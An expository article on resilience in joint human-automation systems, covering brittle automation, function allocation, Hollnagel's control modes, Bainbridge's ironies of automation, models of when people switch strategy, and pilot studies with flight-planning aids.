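# Resilience in joint cognitive systems: how people's changing strategies sustain performance when automation is brittle

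## What joint cognitive systems, brittleness and resilience mean

A joint cognitive system is a group of people and machines that pursue a goal together and that researchers study as one unit. A driver with a navigation app is a small example. On most days the app picks the route and the driver follows it. One day a river floods a road that the app still marks as open, and every new route leads back to the water. The driver turns off the spoken directions, keeps the map on the screen to see which way the town is, and follows road signs and advice from someone at a petrol station. The trip takes longer than usual, but the driver arrives.

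The app in this example is brittle, meaning it works well in the conditions its designers foresaw and badly outside them. The driver and the app together are resilient, because the driver kept control of the trip by changing strategy. A strategy here is one of several ways of doing the same work, including the choice of which tools to use and how closely to watch them.

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods laid the foundations for this kind of analysis in the early 1980s, in a field they named cognitive systems engineering. Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, aerospace engineers then both at the Georgia Institute of Technology, later argued that the way designers divide work between people and machines can allow people to change strategy or prevent them from doing so.

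### People and machines as one unit

Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, defines a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and modify its actions. People are cognitive systems, and some machines do enough of this to count too. According to *Understanding Cognitive Work* (Sanderson, 2017), Hollnagel and Woods later defined a joint cognitive system broadly, as a cognitive system combined with at least one other, or with objects or rules that it uses in its work. The driver, the app and the traffic rules together meet this definition.

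Woods argued for treating person and machine as a joint unit by examining the advice programs AI researchers were building in the 1980s. The researchers judged these programs by how often their solutions were correct. In use, a person typed in data when prompted, then accepted or rejected the program's solution. The person served as an interface between the machine and the world but was still responsible for the outcome. A user who accepted every solution had in effect stopped deciding, while the program was no help to one who rejected them all.

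Woods quotes an engineer's complaint about programs that lay out integrated circuits. Such a program may finish the job except for five wires, which it leaves for the engineer. The engineer does not know why the program put everything else where it did, and so has to think through the whole problem from the beginning. The program therefore saves the engineer little thinking, even though it places nearly all the wires.

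According to Woods, mathematical models of an automatic alarm followed by a human decision maker show that the pair can perform much better or much worse than the alarm alone. Testing the alarm by itself would therefore not show how well the pair performs. That depends mainly on how much evidence it takes to trigger the alarm, how busy the person is and how they monitor. Even a sensitive alarm gives the person little useful evidence if it is strongly biased towards sounding or staying silent.

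In Woods's account, as Sanderson describes it, agents, their tools and the outside world are so closely linked that researchers cannot study each alone and add up the results. Good evidence therefore has to come from qualified people who face realistic demands with representative tools. Many laboratory experiments with students do not meet this standard.

Hollnagel and Woods reject the idea of substitution, the belief that a designer can give a person's task to a machine and leave the rest of the work unchanged. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that automation changes human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. For example, a driver who once planned routes from a paper map now has to notice when the navigation app is wrong. After years of using the app, the driver may also know fewer of the back roads needed for a detour.

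### Dividing the work

Function allocation is the design decision about which person or machine does which part of the work. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who work at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describe its usual aim in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role of Automation* as making the most of the strengths of each while limiting the effect of their weaknesses. They note that designers seldom find full automation both necessary and achievable. Most systems therefore need to divide the work between people and machines.

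The best-known guide to that division is the Fitts list, from a 1951 report on air traffic control that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited. It lists people as better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. It lists machines as better at responding quickly and precisely with great force, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once. Engineers also call it the MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

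Some of the entries are out of date. Dickerson and colleagues point out that AI now rivals or exceeds people at some tasks once thought uniquely human, and they doubt that a fixed two-column list still has a role. Dekker and Woods raise a different objection, that even a machine that does its task perfectly changes the work of the people around it.

Defenders of the list reply that a designer must at some point decide whether to automate a given function, and that advice about making people and machines cooperate does not settle the question. The 1951 report was also more cautious than its reputation suggests. Its writers doubted that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down, and they expected pilots who relied on an autopilot to lose some of their skill at flying by hand.

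Levels of automation describe the division of work between person and machine more finely than a choice of one or the other. At the bottom of a typical scale, the person does everything. Further up, the machine suggests an action, or carries one out if the person approves, and at the top it acts without consulting anyone. Feigh and Pritchett, in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, object that these scales describe what the machine does and include little about the person. A pilot too busy to check the advice of a machine at a low level may simply carry it out, and users may override a machine at a high level so often that it has little influence.

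Designers who start from the machine's abilities often automate as many functions as the technology permits and leave people the rest. Feigh and Pritchett use an older term for this, leftover allocation. The easiest functions to automate are standard ones in conditions that a designer can clearly define. People are then left to watch the automation during normal operation, which they do poorly over long periods, and to handle off-nominal situations, which fall outside the normal conditions that designers mainly planned for. The automation helps them least in these off-nominal situations, where they most need help. The leftover functions may also have little to do with one another, which makes them hard to organise into a sensible job. Feigh and Pritchett treat this as one of several failures that a deliberate division of work should avoid.

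### Brittle automation and reliable systems

The boundary conditions of a piece of automation are the limits of the circumstances in which it works as intended. Many automatic flight systems, for example, are not approved to control an aircraft in an unusual attitude or when ice may have built up on vital sensors. Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance beyond such limits. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, adds that a boundary can be crisp or blurred, can move over time, and is often not where the people in charge believe it is. Woods judges that systems are generally more brittle than those people realise.

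Woods applies the word "brittle" to whole systems, while Feigh and Pritchett apply it to automation. A system can include brittle automation without being brittle as a whole. When the navigation app failed at the flooded road, the driver had another way to continue the trip. If the driver had had no signs, no map and no one to ask, the joint system would have been brittle too.

A system can also be reliable and brittle at once. Reliability is an average over the cases that a system actually meets. If a share *q* of cases falls outside the boundary conditions, the overall success rate is

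*R* = (1 − *q*) × *r*<sub>in</sub> + *q* × *r*<sub>out</sub>

where *r*<sub>in</sub> and *r*<sub>out</sub> are the success rates inside and outside the boundary. Suppose two systems each handle 10,000 cases a year, ten of them outside. System A succeeds in every ordinary case and in none of the ten, for a rate of 99.9%. System B fails in 20 ordinary cases but succeeds in nine of the ten unusual ones, for a rate of 99.79%. System A has the better record and is far more brittle. When *q* is small, the record contains almost no information about *r*<sub>out</sub>.

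Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, makes the stronger claim that as systems grow larger and their parts depend more on one another, average performance rises and so does the proportion of large collapses. Woods draws on a 2000 paper by Jean Carlson and John Doyle about systems "robust to perturbations they were designed to handle, yet fragile to unexpected perturbations". The rest of the support comes from cases, including the computer failures that stopped online financial services at the British bank TSB in 2018. These cases show that collapses happen in systems with improving records, but not whether the proportion of large collapses is rising.

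Woods also argues that brittle systems would fail more often if people did not keep catching problems before they spread. Skilled people do this so smoothly that the difficulty hardly shows. Managers who see only the good record may credit the plan or the automation, and then cut the slack or discretion that made the record possible.

### Senses of resilience

People use the word "resilience" to mean several different things, which Woods (2015) sorts into four concepts in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*. A study that supports one concept may provide no evidence about the others. The examples below use an electricity network to show the differences. Some come from the Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts*, a note from the US Naval Postgraduate School on protecting military infrastructure.

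Rebound is recovery after a shock. After a storm, for example, it can be measured by how much service returns and how soon. Repair crews who can reach broken equipment quickly improve rebound.

Robustness is the ability to absorb disturbances that the designers have modelled. Stronger poles, for example, make a power grid more robust, and an engineer can test this by counting how many are left standing at different wind speeds. Greater robustness can have drawbacks. Composite poles withstand more than wooden ones, but they are more expensive and harder to replace after a failure.

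Graceful extensibility, Woods's own term, is a system's ability to stretch its performance when a surprise challenges its boundaries. Testing the system against a list of known disturbances shows little about this ability, because a surprise is not on the list. A storm that nobody planned for provides more relevant evidence, such as whether the utility borrows crews, changes its priorities and keeps hospitals supplied while other service declines. For evidence, Woods compares cases in which people developed this ability with cases in which they lost it or used it up.

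Woods also proposes monitoring the risk of saturation, which compares the capacity a system has left with what it will soon need. A utility with eight of its ten repair crews already out has two left. If the next storm will need four, the utility is close to collapse, even though it has met every demand so far. Saturation is one of several ways adaptation can fail.

Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting through repeated cycles of change. Small local grids that can take on new functions may help a power network do this. To show that a network has this ability, a researcher would need a record over years in which the equipment, the demand and the staff all changed, because handling one storm well would not be enough evidence.

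Resilience in the last two senses is hard to measure. Woods insists that adaptive capacity, a readiness to change plans and methods, exists before anyone uses it. In a quiet year, a system with plenty of that readiness can look identical to a system with none. In a slide deck also titled *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods makes the practical point that responding to surprise takes investment in advance.

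Feigh and Pritchett use resilience in a narrower sense. Their sense is closest to graceful extensibility, but it concerns the people doing the work and the choices open to them. A team is resilient if it keeps control of an unexpected situation, which is easier when its members can choose strategies that fit both the situation and their own abilities. The driver showed this kind of resilience by switching from spoken directions to road signs without gaining any new resources.

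Showing resilience in this sense requires evidence that people changed how they worked and that performance held up as a result. If performance holds without a change of strategy, the system may simply be robust. If people change strategy and performance still collapses, they adapted without success. The most convincing evidence would compare similar people in the same situation under different divisions of work, some that allowed a change of strategy and some that blocked it.

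### Four modes of control

The right strategy depends partly on how far ahead a person can plan. Hollnagel described this in 1993 using four modes of cognitive control: strategic, tactical, opportunistic and scrambled. An airline manager uses all four. The manager may oversee 40 to 50 departures an hour, and responds to storms and breakdowns by delaying or cancelling flights, swapping aircraft and calling in reserve crews.

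One manager can move through four modes of control on a day that goes wrong. In the morning, a single aircraft needs repair. The manager compares several swaps and checks which would leave aircraft and crews in the right cities for the next day. This is strategic control, which takes a long view and considers higher goals. Around noon, storms close in on one airport, and the manager works through familiar procedures for the next few hours of flights. Control is now tactical, because the manager still has a plan but it stays close to the immediate situation. By late afternoon, several aircraft have diverted. Control is now opportunistic, because the manager deals with whichever problem is most prominent on the screen or whichever airport is on the phone. Then the flight display fails and control becomes scrambled, with the manager cancelling a flight, reinstating it and cancelling another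 with no discernible plan.

The manager recovers by delaying the whole fleet by an hour. This is crude, because it holds back flights that could have left on time, but it gives the manager time to plan again. Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues report in *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task* that real managers weigh many alternatives on quiet days and resort to sweeping measures like this on bad ones.

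In Hollnagel's model, people's mode of control depends largely on how much time they believe they have. Under scrambled control, a wrong action uses up time and deepens the panic, while a correct one brings the goal closer and makes the remaining time seem longer. In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues examined whether people pass through the modes in order. They had 24 teams of four run a simulated gas network for about an hour, and a researcher assigned each minute of video to a mode. Of the 280 mode changes they recorded, 275 were between neighbouring modes. The result fits the model well, but depends on the researcher's judgment, and a coder who expects gradual change may be inclined to see it. A second coder checked three of the 24 tapes and largely agreed.

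People may not always do best by aiming for strategic control, although Hollnagel described it as the ideal. Feigh and colleagues asked 16 students to reschedule a small airline's flights within 3, 8, 13 or 18 minutes. The students rated their own control as less strategic with three minutes than with 13 or 18. Some of the poorer solutions came from students who reported scrambled control, but others came from students who reported tactical control with only three minutes. Feigh and colleagues suggest that these students tried to plan more carefully than the time allowed. The finding is tentative because the participants were novices who rated themselves. If it holds for professionals, a decision aid that always pushes its user towards careful planning could lead to worse solutions when time is short.

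## How dividing work between people and machines keeps or removes the choice of strategy

The division of work between people and machines can leave people several strategies or only one. A decision aid that pushes its user towards one way of working is a small example of how it can narrow the choice. Designers often settle the division before anyone draws a screen or writes a procedure. In 2014 Feigh and Pritchett set out five requirements that any division of work should meet. They derived these from problems that earlier researchers had reported, and did not claim that one division could be best for every kind of operation.

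### Five requirements

1. Each person or machine can perform every function assigned to it.
2. Each can perform its whole set of functions together, under realistic conditions.
3. The team can manage the teamwork that the division creates.
4. The division supports the dynamics of the work, meaning the way the situation and the tasks change over time.
5. Designers choose the division deliberately, and early.

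A pilot who can do each task alone may still be unable to do them all at once. When an air traffic controller reroutes a highly automated airliner, the crew suddenly has to reprogram the flight computer, answer the controller and find new charts. The automation lowers the crew's average workload but creates a spike when the route changes. Feigh and Pritchett compare the problem to staffing a fire station, which needs enough firefighters for an emergency rather than for an average day.

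Taskwork is work on the job itself, such as changing an aircraft's speed. Teamwork is the coordination and monitoring that sharing the job creates, such as entering a target speed and checking that the autopilot holds it. Teamwork can add more work than the machine saves. Pritchett cites a 2019 finding by IJtsma that astronauts could spend more time on a spacewalk job with robots than without them, because they had to check the robots' work.

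Some conflicts appear only when the work is under way. Suppose a pilot controls the aircraft's pitch by hand while an autothrottle controls engine power. Pitch and speed affect each other in flight, so the pilot has to correct the pitch whenever the autothrottle changes the speed, even though the division looks clean on paper. Feigh and Pritchett therefore want designers to simulate a division of work before building the technology. Once a company has paid for the technology, it may decide that a redesign costs too much and try to fix a poor division with procedures and training.

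Hollnagel and Dekker (2025), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to the thinking behind such fixes. In their view, human factors engineering relies on training, procedures, design and automation to manage human variability, which it tends to treat as a liability to remove or control. If people sustain performance by varying how they work, removing that variability also removes some of what keeps the system working.

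### From brittle automation to a fixed strategy

Feigh and Pritchett discuss resilience as part of the requirement to support the dynamics of the work. They argue that automation is brittle, that people can sustain performance by changing strategy, and that a rigid division of work can remove their choice of strategy. Each step depends on a premise that may be true in one workplace and false in another.

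When automation performs a key function, a situation outside its boundary conditions threatens the whole team's control. Depending on the automation is a disadvantage only if such situations occur and another way of doing the work would succeed more often in them.

A change of strategy helps in these situations only if people recognise that circumstances have changed, know a better strategy and can carry it out. The students who tried to plan carefully with only three minutes to reschedule an airline's flights may have gone wrong in choosing that strategy.

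A rigid division of work can remove the choice of strategy, particularly when the automation requires a set sequence of actions from its user. In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a final report to NASA on work at Georgia Tech between 2006 and 2010, Johnson explains that this happens because choosing a division of work is already choosing a strategy, which then limits the strategies available for other tasks. For example, a pilot who hands the flight path to the computer also takes on the tasks of programming and checking the computer.

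People often follow a division of work only in part, although the last step assumes that they are bound by it. Feigh and Pritchett report that when a division is too prescriptive, people work around it or stop using the automation. A workaround gives them back a second strategy, but probably one for which they have neither training nor the right displays.

Feigh and Pritchett argue from a literature review and first principles, without a new experiment, that giving key functions to automation "may" degrade resilience. Someone could accept that automation is brittle and still prefer a fixed division of work, believing that one strategy works well enough in all conditions or that people choose badly under pressure. Johnson's report turns the issues behind their argument into eight metrics and applies them to a simulated airliner descent.

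In a 2024 commentary on automation failures, Pritchett recommended enough flexibility to "let the user finish the design", because something is always going wrong in a complex operation. Pritchett does not expect any design to anticipate all the variations that will arise during its lifetime.

Pilots choose how to work with automation as well as whether to switch it on. A captain may engage the autopilot and either trust it or watch it closely. Another may fly by hand but follow the automation's guidance so faithfully that the machine effectively determines the flight path. Pritchett believes that experts' strategies are rational because experts are well adapted to their work, but concedes that researchers lack good descriptions of how experts choose a strategy.

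### When leaving an aid unused makes sense

When people can switch an aid on and off, whether they keep a choice of strategy depends partly on how much effort the switching takes. *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991), a technical report later published in a journal as Kirlik (1993), examined an autopilot that nobody used as its designers intended.

Young men from a university flew a simulated scout helicopter. Those who worked alone also had to type commands to four other helicopters. A good pilot could fly faster and use less fuel than the autopilot, so the experimenters expected them to fly by hand most of the time and engage the autopilot whenever they had to type. None of the five who worked alone followed this pattern. Two used the autopilot almost all the time and one hardly used it. The other two used both methods, but were no more likely to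 use the autopilot when they were typing.

The likely reason was that setting the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, while a typing session lasted only 5 to 15 seconds and some of the commands were urgent. Kirlik tested this explanation with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a system that moves between states and earns rewards at a rate that depends on the state and the action chosen. The model's four states combined manual or automatic flight with typing or no typing.

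In the model, flying on autopilot adds 1 unit of reward a second, whether or not the person is typing. Flying by hand adds *M* units a second, but nothing during typing. Setting the autopilot adds nothing, and each second of delay to the typing subtracts *P* units. An algorithm finds the policy with the highest average reward. Kirlik assumed that each typing session lasted 10 seconds, with an average of 40 seconds between sessions.

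If a pilot is 40% better than the autopilot (*M* = 1.4), flying by hand throughout earns 1.4 units for 40 of every 50 seconds, or about 1.1 units a second. Using the autopilot throughout earns 1. If delays carry no penalty and the autopilot takes one second to set, the best policy is to engage it for each typing session, which earns about 1.3. If it flies equally well but takes more than seven seconds to set, the best policy is to leave it off and accept 1.1.

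A penalty for delay narrows the options further. With *P* set at 5, switching back and forth was the best policy only when the autopilot took a second or less to set. Otherwise it was best to use one method throughout, and the better method depended on how well the person flew. The three participants who stuck to a single method may therefore have chosen well.

The evidence is limited to five people. Kirlik built the model after seeing what they did and could not measure the penalty precisely. The model describes what a well-adapted person would do, not how the participants actually decided. It still shows that an aid can perform well but be a poor choice for the job as a whole.

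*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) describes disuse, or using an aid too little, and misuse, or relying on it too much, as common problems. An observer cannot tell whether an unused aid is a case of disuse without knowing how long it takes to set up and what other work is waiting. Similarly, an aircraft manual may list a dozen flight modes when the crew has time to reach only two.

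### Practice and the ability to take over

People also lose the choice of a strategy when they can no longer carry it out. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem mainly in process plants, where machines ran normal operation and people took over when something went wrong. Automation took away the routine work that had kept them able to do so.

Controlling a process by hand requires a feel for how strongly and how soon to act. An experienced operator can move the process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of monitoring automation, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner and be unable to tell whether a swing comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than ordinary control.

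The ability to think of a new strategy also fades. According to Bainbridge, people generate strategies for unusual situations from their knowledge of how the process behaves. They acquire that knowledge by acting and seeing the results, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a weak substitute. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Researchers have since begun to look for similar losses in people who work with AI.

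Watching the automation does little to preserve these skills, and attention soon fades. Bainbridge cites laboratory research in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge suggested having operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise regularly on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for such faults has to concentrate on general strategies. Bainbridge also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the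 instructions don't cover. The most reliable automation may require the most training, because it gives operators the fewest chances to practise.

Coherent roles help people keep both skill and understanding. Feigh and Pritchett consider a role coherent when its functions draw on the same information and serve goals the person can see. For example, one pilot might be responsible for everything that affects the aircraft's descent, including its speed, altitude and remaining distance. That pilot learns during ordinary work most of what they would need to know to change the plan. A pilot with unrelated leftover tasks would have to gather that information first.

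### Time to notice, decide and recover

Even a practised crew with a good alternative can run out of time. In the 2024 commentary, Pritchett wants researchers to establish two things before they expect a person to catch failures of automation. One is whether the person could detect the failure at all, given the information on hand and what they know about the automation. The other is whether they could then take control and recover, given a reasonable reaction time and the speed at which the system responds. The two can be combined in an inequality:

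*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>recover</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>available</sub>

Here *t*<sub>available</sub> is the time between the start of the failure and the point at which recovery is no longer possible.

In an invented example, an autopilot starts an unwanted climb that will bring the aircraft too close to another one in 30 seconds. The crew needs 5 seconds to decide what to do and 12 seconds to level off, which leaves 13 seconds to notice the climb. If a pilot checks the altitude every 20 seconds and the climb is equally likely to begin at any moment between checks, the pilot will notice too late 35% of the time, even without missing a check.

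Some automation makes people slower to notice faults. Bainbridge points out that automatic control can compensate for a developing fault, hiding it until it is too large to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and thought it a mistake to build machines whose performance declines gradually, as a person's does. Pritchett compares automation to an employee who stays silent until a crisis is well advanced, and who is much harder to supervise than one who gives early warning.

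The person also needs the right information. Someone who checks a colleague's work may check only the result, or also the information and reasoning behind it, which takes far longer. Pritchett describes research by Fickett on small electric aircraft in which a person has to confirm that the battery holds enough charge for the next flight. A check made while the battery is still charging, or by someone who does not know the load, the wind and the battery's condition, can miss a shortage or raise a false alarm, however diligent the person is.

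A crew can decide quickly if it does not have to find the cause. Pritchett says operators usually first try to restore a stable state, often by disconnecting the automation, and then consider the next step. More complex decisions take more preparation. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation has no such time to prepare and must act on very little information.

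Well-rehearsed manual responses can buy time when a failure develops over minutes. For failures that take only seconds, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

Pritchett names two airliner systems that meet something like this standard. One translates the pilot's control inputs into movements of the control surfaces, and the other manages the engines. Pilots cannot intervene in either during flight, so regulators examine both with particular care, and a pilot who doubts them before departure can refuse to take off. In Pritchett's view, every other airliner system, including the autopilot, needs a person who watches it constantly and intervenes when in doubt.

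### Responsibility without usable authority

The person who has to intervene is usually also accountable for the result. Feigh and Pritchett define authority as the assignment to carry out a function, and responsibility as legal and organisational accountability for its outcome. Designers can give a machine the authority to fly a descent, but the pilot remains responsible because a machine cannot be held accountable.

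Woods called this trap the responsibility-authority double bind. The user of an advice program has the formal right to override it, but the penalty for a wrong override may be so heavy that the user never does. Another user may look for reasons to distrust the machine and reject all its advice. By contrast, when people refer a problem to a human specialist, they generally hand over both the authority to decide and the responsibility for the decision.

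A conscientious user might solve the problem independently and then compare the result with the machine's answer. This preserves the user's judgment but saves no work, and it can worsen performance. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance declined with computer aid because operators made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer. Woods added that researchers knew very little about how well people could tell good machine solutions from bad ones, or how much expertise this took.

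Lack of time or knowledge removes a person's choice of strategy just as lack of permission does. Johnson's report describes pilots who cannot verify the automation's output as "cognitively railroaded" into following it. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, lists seven levels of authority that a supervisor can give a subordinate, from full authority to none. At the "override" level, the subordinate may go ahead unless the supervisor steps in. Miller acknowledges that this right to step in does not guarantee that a person can do so soon enough or without destabilising the system.

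To have authority that matches their responsibility, a person therefore needs more than the ability to switch the automation off. They also need enough information to judge it, enough time to act and an alternative that works. Pritchett objects to blaming failures on complacency when these are missing. Companies often justify automation as a way to eliminate human error, but when it fails, the courts may still blame the person for not taking over quickly enough. Pritchett thinks that engineers who know a task is impossible have an ethical duty to say so.

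### What a second strategy is worth

To see how these conditions combine, suppose that 95% of cases are normal and 5% are abnormal. Strategy A relies heavily on automation and succeeds in 99% of normal cases and 40% of abnormal ones. Strategy B involves more manual work and succeeds in 96% of normal cases and 85% of abnormal ones.

| Policy | Success in normal cases | Success in abnormal cases | Overall success |
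|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 99% | 40% | 96.05% |
| Always B | 96% | 85% | 95.45% |
| A in normal cases, B in abnormal ones | 99% | 85% | 98.30% |

If the designers have to fix one strategy, A is the better choice on average. A team that always switches at the right time does better than a team fixed on either strategy. It has 170 failures in 10,000 cases, compared with 395 for a team that always uses A.

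Real teams will not switch every time. Let *q* now stand for the share of abnormal cases in which people change to B soon enough for it to work as well as usual. The gain over always using A, in percentage points, is

5 × (0.85 − 0.40) × *q* = 2.25*q*

If people catch half the abnormal cases in time, the gain is 1.125 points. If they always notice too late, *q* is zero and so is the gain, even though the procedures still permit both strategies.

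Lost skill also reduces the gain. Suppose people have practised B so little that its success rate in abnormal conditions falls from 85% to 60%. The gain is then only 1*q* points. If the success rate falls to 40%, the gain disappears, and below 40% people do better to stay with A even when they recognise the problem immediately.

Unnecessary switching also lowers the success rate. In normal cases, B succeeds three percentage points less often than A, so using B in a fraction *f* of them lowers overall success by 2.85*f* points. A team that catches half the abnormal cases in time but also uses B in 40% of the normal ones does slightly worse than a team that always uses A.

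The same loss applies to Bainbridge's suggestion of regular hands-on control. Using B for practice in one normal case out of ten lowers the overall success rate by 0.285 percentage points. If people catch 80% of abnormal cases in time, the practice makes up for this loss when it keeps B's success rate in those cases at least 7.1 percentage points higher than it would be without practice. A manager who looks only at results in normal conditions would see the loss but not the benefit.

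### Predictability and agreed plays

Freedom to change strategy can make work harder for the rest of the team. A first officer who does not know whether the captain or the autopilot is controlling the speed cannot check it properly. People rely on regularity to plan ahead, and a division of work that keeps shifting is one more source of surprise. Feigh and Pritchett acknowledge this problem and describe a trade-off between keeping the work predictable and reassigning functions as conditions change.

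Procedures keep work regular by helping people remember steps and making different crews' actions consistent. Johnson notes that pilots whose checklist is interrupted are prone to skip a step or abandon the rest, so improvising around a procedure can create a new hazard. According to research on human teams that Johnson draws on, good teams under pressure cut down on explicit discussion and rely on shared habits from training and experience. Teams that change how they coordinate without a strategy can disrupt their members' work.

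Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, proposed a way to delegate work modeled on a sports team's playbook, a set of plans that every player learns before the game. A supervisor and the automation share a model that breaks large tasks into smaller ones. The supervisor can hand over a whole task by naming it, or keep some choice of strategy by giving instructions about its parts. They built a prototype for planning the missions of uncrewed aircraft.

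Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, uses an example from American football to explain how a play works. In a "Hail Mary", several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The name conveys the goal and a limited range of ways to reach it, so teammates know roughly what will happen, but each can still dodge and adjust. The quarterback can also tell particular players where to run, but that takes a longer conversation.

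Because everyone knows what to expect, the team can reserve communication for departures from the plan. In Miller's example, an anaesthetist supervising several colleagues reviews their plans at the start and receives occasional updates, but a serious deviation justifies an interruption. In the invented example, an agreed signal for changing to strategy B could both raise *q* and reduce unnecessary switching, provided the team has practised B.

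Miller writes that delegation is "not a panacea". No play spells out everything, and human players fill the gaps with common sense and rules they all take for granted. A machine may lack those rules or apply different ones. For example, an uncrewed aircraft might carry out a play correctly but use up the fuel it needs to return. Miller wants the machine to warn the supervisor of such a consequence before it begins. People also have to prepare plays in advance, so a real surprise may fit none of them.

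Johnson's report credits the playbook approach with improving a human-automated team's performance, but notes that designers had not widely adopted it. *Designing by Degree* presents a related idea in three patterns for sharing work between people and an uncrewed naval vessel. The first delegates tasks throughout, the second delegates goals throughout, and the third uses different levels of automation at different stages of a decision. Specialists judged that the third pattern best reflected operational, regulatory and technical realities, but their judgment does not show how a crew using it would perform when the vessel's automation failed.

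## Technicians and pilots using advice systems that fail outside their design

People using an advice system can reject its advice and solve the problem another way. Experiments with technicians and airline pilots suggest that the system's design affects which strategies people choose, including when the advice is poor.

### Technicians as data gatherers

In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians who diagnosed faults with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge to a problem. As with the advice programs that Woods criticised, the person's main role was to supply data. Technicians who wanted to reason about the fault had to do so separately from answering the system's questions.

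Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) report in *Behind Human Error* that this arrangement proved very brittle when something complicated the diagnosis, such as a new fault, unusual conditions, a technician's slip in following an instruction, or a mistake in the program. Someone then has to notice that the diagnosis has gone wrong and correct it.

Suppose the system prompts the technician for the voltage at one terminal, and the technician measures the next one by mistake. The system then rules out the real fault, and its next questions are about parts that work. A technician who only answers the questions has little reason to suspect a mistake, but one who has formed an idea of the fault may notice that the questions no longer make sense and measure again.

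Human advisers can cause similar problems. Woods describes 1980 research by Alty and Coombs on people who asked specialists for advice. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the specialist asked for particular facts, thought about them and announced a solution, but explained little of how they had reached it.

Some designers of early expert systems blamed users for not accepting a program's solutions. One proposal was to let doctors enter facts they considered important, even if the program did not use them. Woods thought poor acceptance was often a symptom of a bad division of work, in which the machine controlled the conversation.

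Hindsight makes the responsibility-authority double bind worse, because a person who rightly distrusts the machine still looks wrong if they then fail to solve the problem alone.

Written instructions are also brittle if people follow them by rote. Woods and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment on assembling an electrical circuit. Participants made more errors when the instructions only listed the steps in order than when the instructions also explained how the steps related to the circuit's structure and function. Adding detail is a limited remedy, because instructions that cover every exception are harder to follow in ordinary cases.

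Users who depart from the instructions can also make mistakes. In studies of real and simulated nuclear power plant accidents, some operators kept following paper instructions after circumstances had changed. Others recognised that the instructions no longer fitted but adapted them badly, for example by missing a side effect.

Hirschhorn described in 1993 how workers at one nuclear plant coped with this problem. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the plant's managers required staff to follow all written procedures exactly. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and changing them officially took a long time. Workers developed a second strategy that they had to hide, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

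In 1985 Woods had also asked how a machine's solution would affect people's search for alternatives. People who diagnose faults can become fixed on an early idea, and a machine that offers its own solution might lead them to consider more possibilities or fewer.

### Three flight-planning aids

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) examined this question with 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience. Each pilot spent about an hour and a half learning to use a computer aid. The pilots then used it to solve four cases, thinking aloud as they decided what an aircraft should do about bad weather ahead.

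One screen showed a map with the aircraft, its route and the weather. Another showed details of each leg of the flight. Pilots could compare up to four routes and view the current weather or a forecast for one hour ahead. The computer calculated the fuel use, arrival time and most economical altitudes for each route.

Layton and colleagues assigned ten pilots at random to each of three versions:

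- **Sketching only:** pilots built a route by clicking on navigational fixes, the named points that aircraft fly between.
- **Route on request:** pilots could sketch, or ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and precipitation.
- **Automatic route:** pilots had both of these tools, and the computer also displayed a route as soon as it detected a problem. It assumed that they wanted no turbulence, no precipitation and the original destination.

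Pilots in the automatic group therefore had all the tools the others had. If having more strategies available were enough to protect people from poor advice, this group should have coped at least as well as the sketchers.

### When the computer's route was good

In the first case, thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland to the Chicago area, and their tops were higher than the aircraft could fly. All 30 pilots went north. Nine of the ten pilots in both the request group and the automatic group took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two sketchers chose that route, and six stayed farther away.

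The sketchers also explored more alternatives. Four of them worked out both a northern and a southern route in detail, which none of the other 20 pilots did. These differences in choice and exploration were statistically significant.

But all the northern routes were reasonable, so the sketchers' extra caution was not clearly an advantage. Two sketchers also wasted fuel by leaving the original route later than they could have.

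Layton and colleagues expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about errors in the forecast, but did not foresee that this would matter in the first case. They noted that they had overlooked the forecast's uncertainty themselves, much like the pilots in the automatic group.

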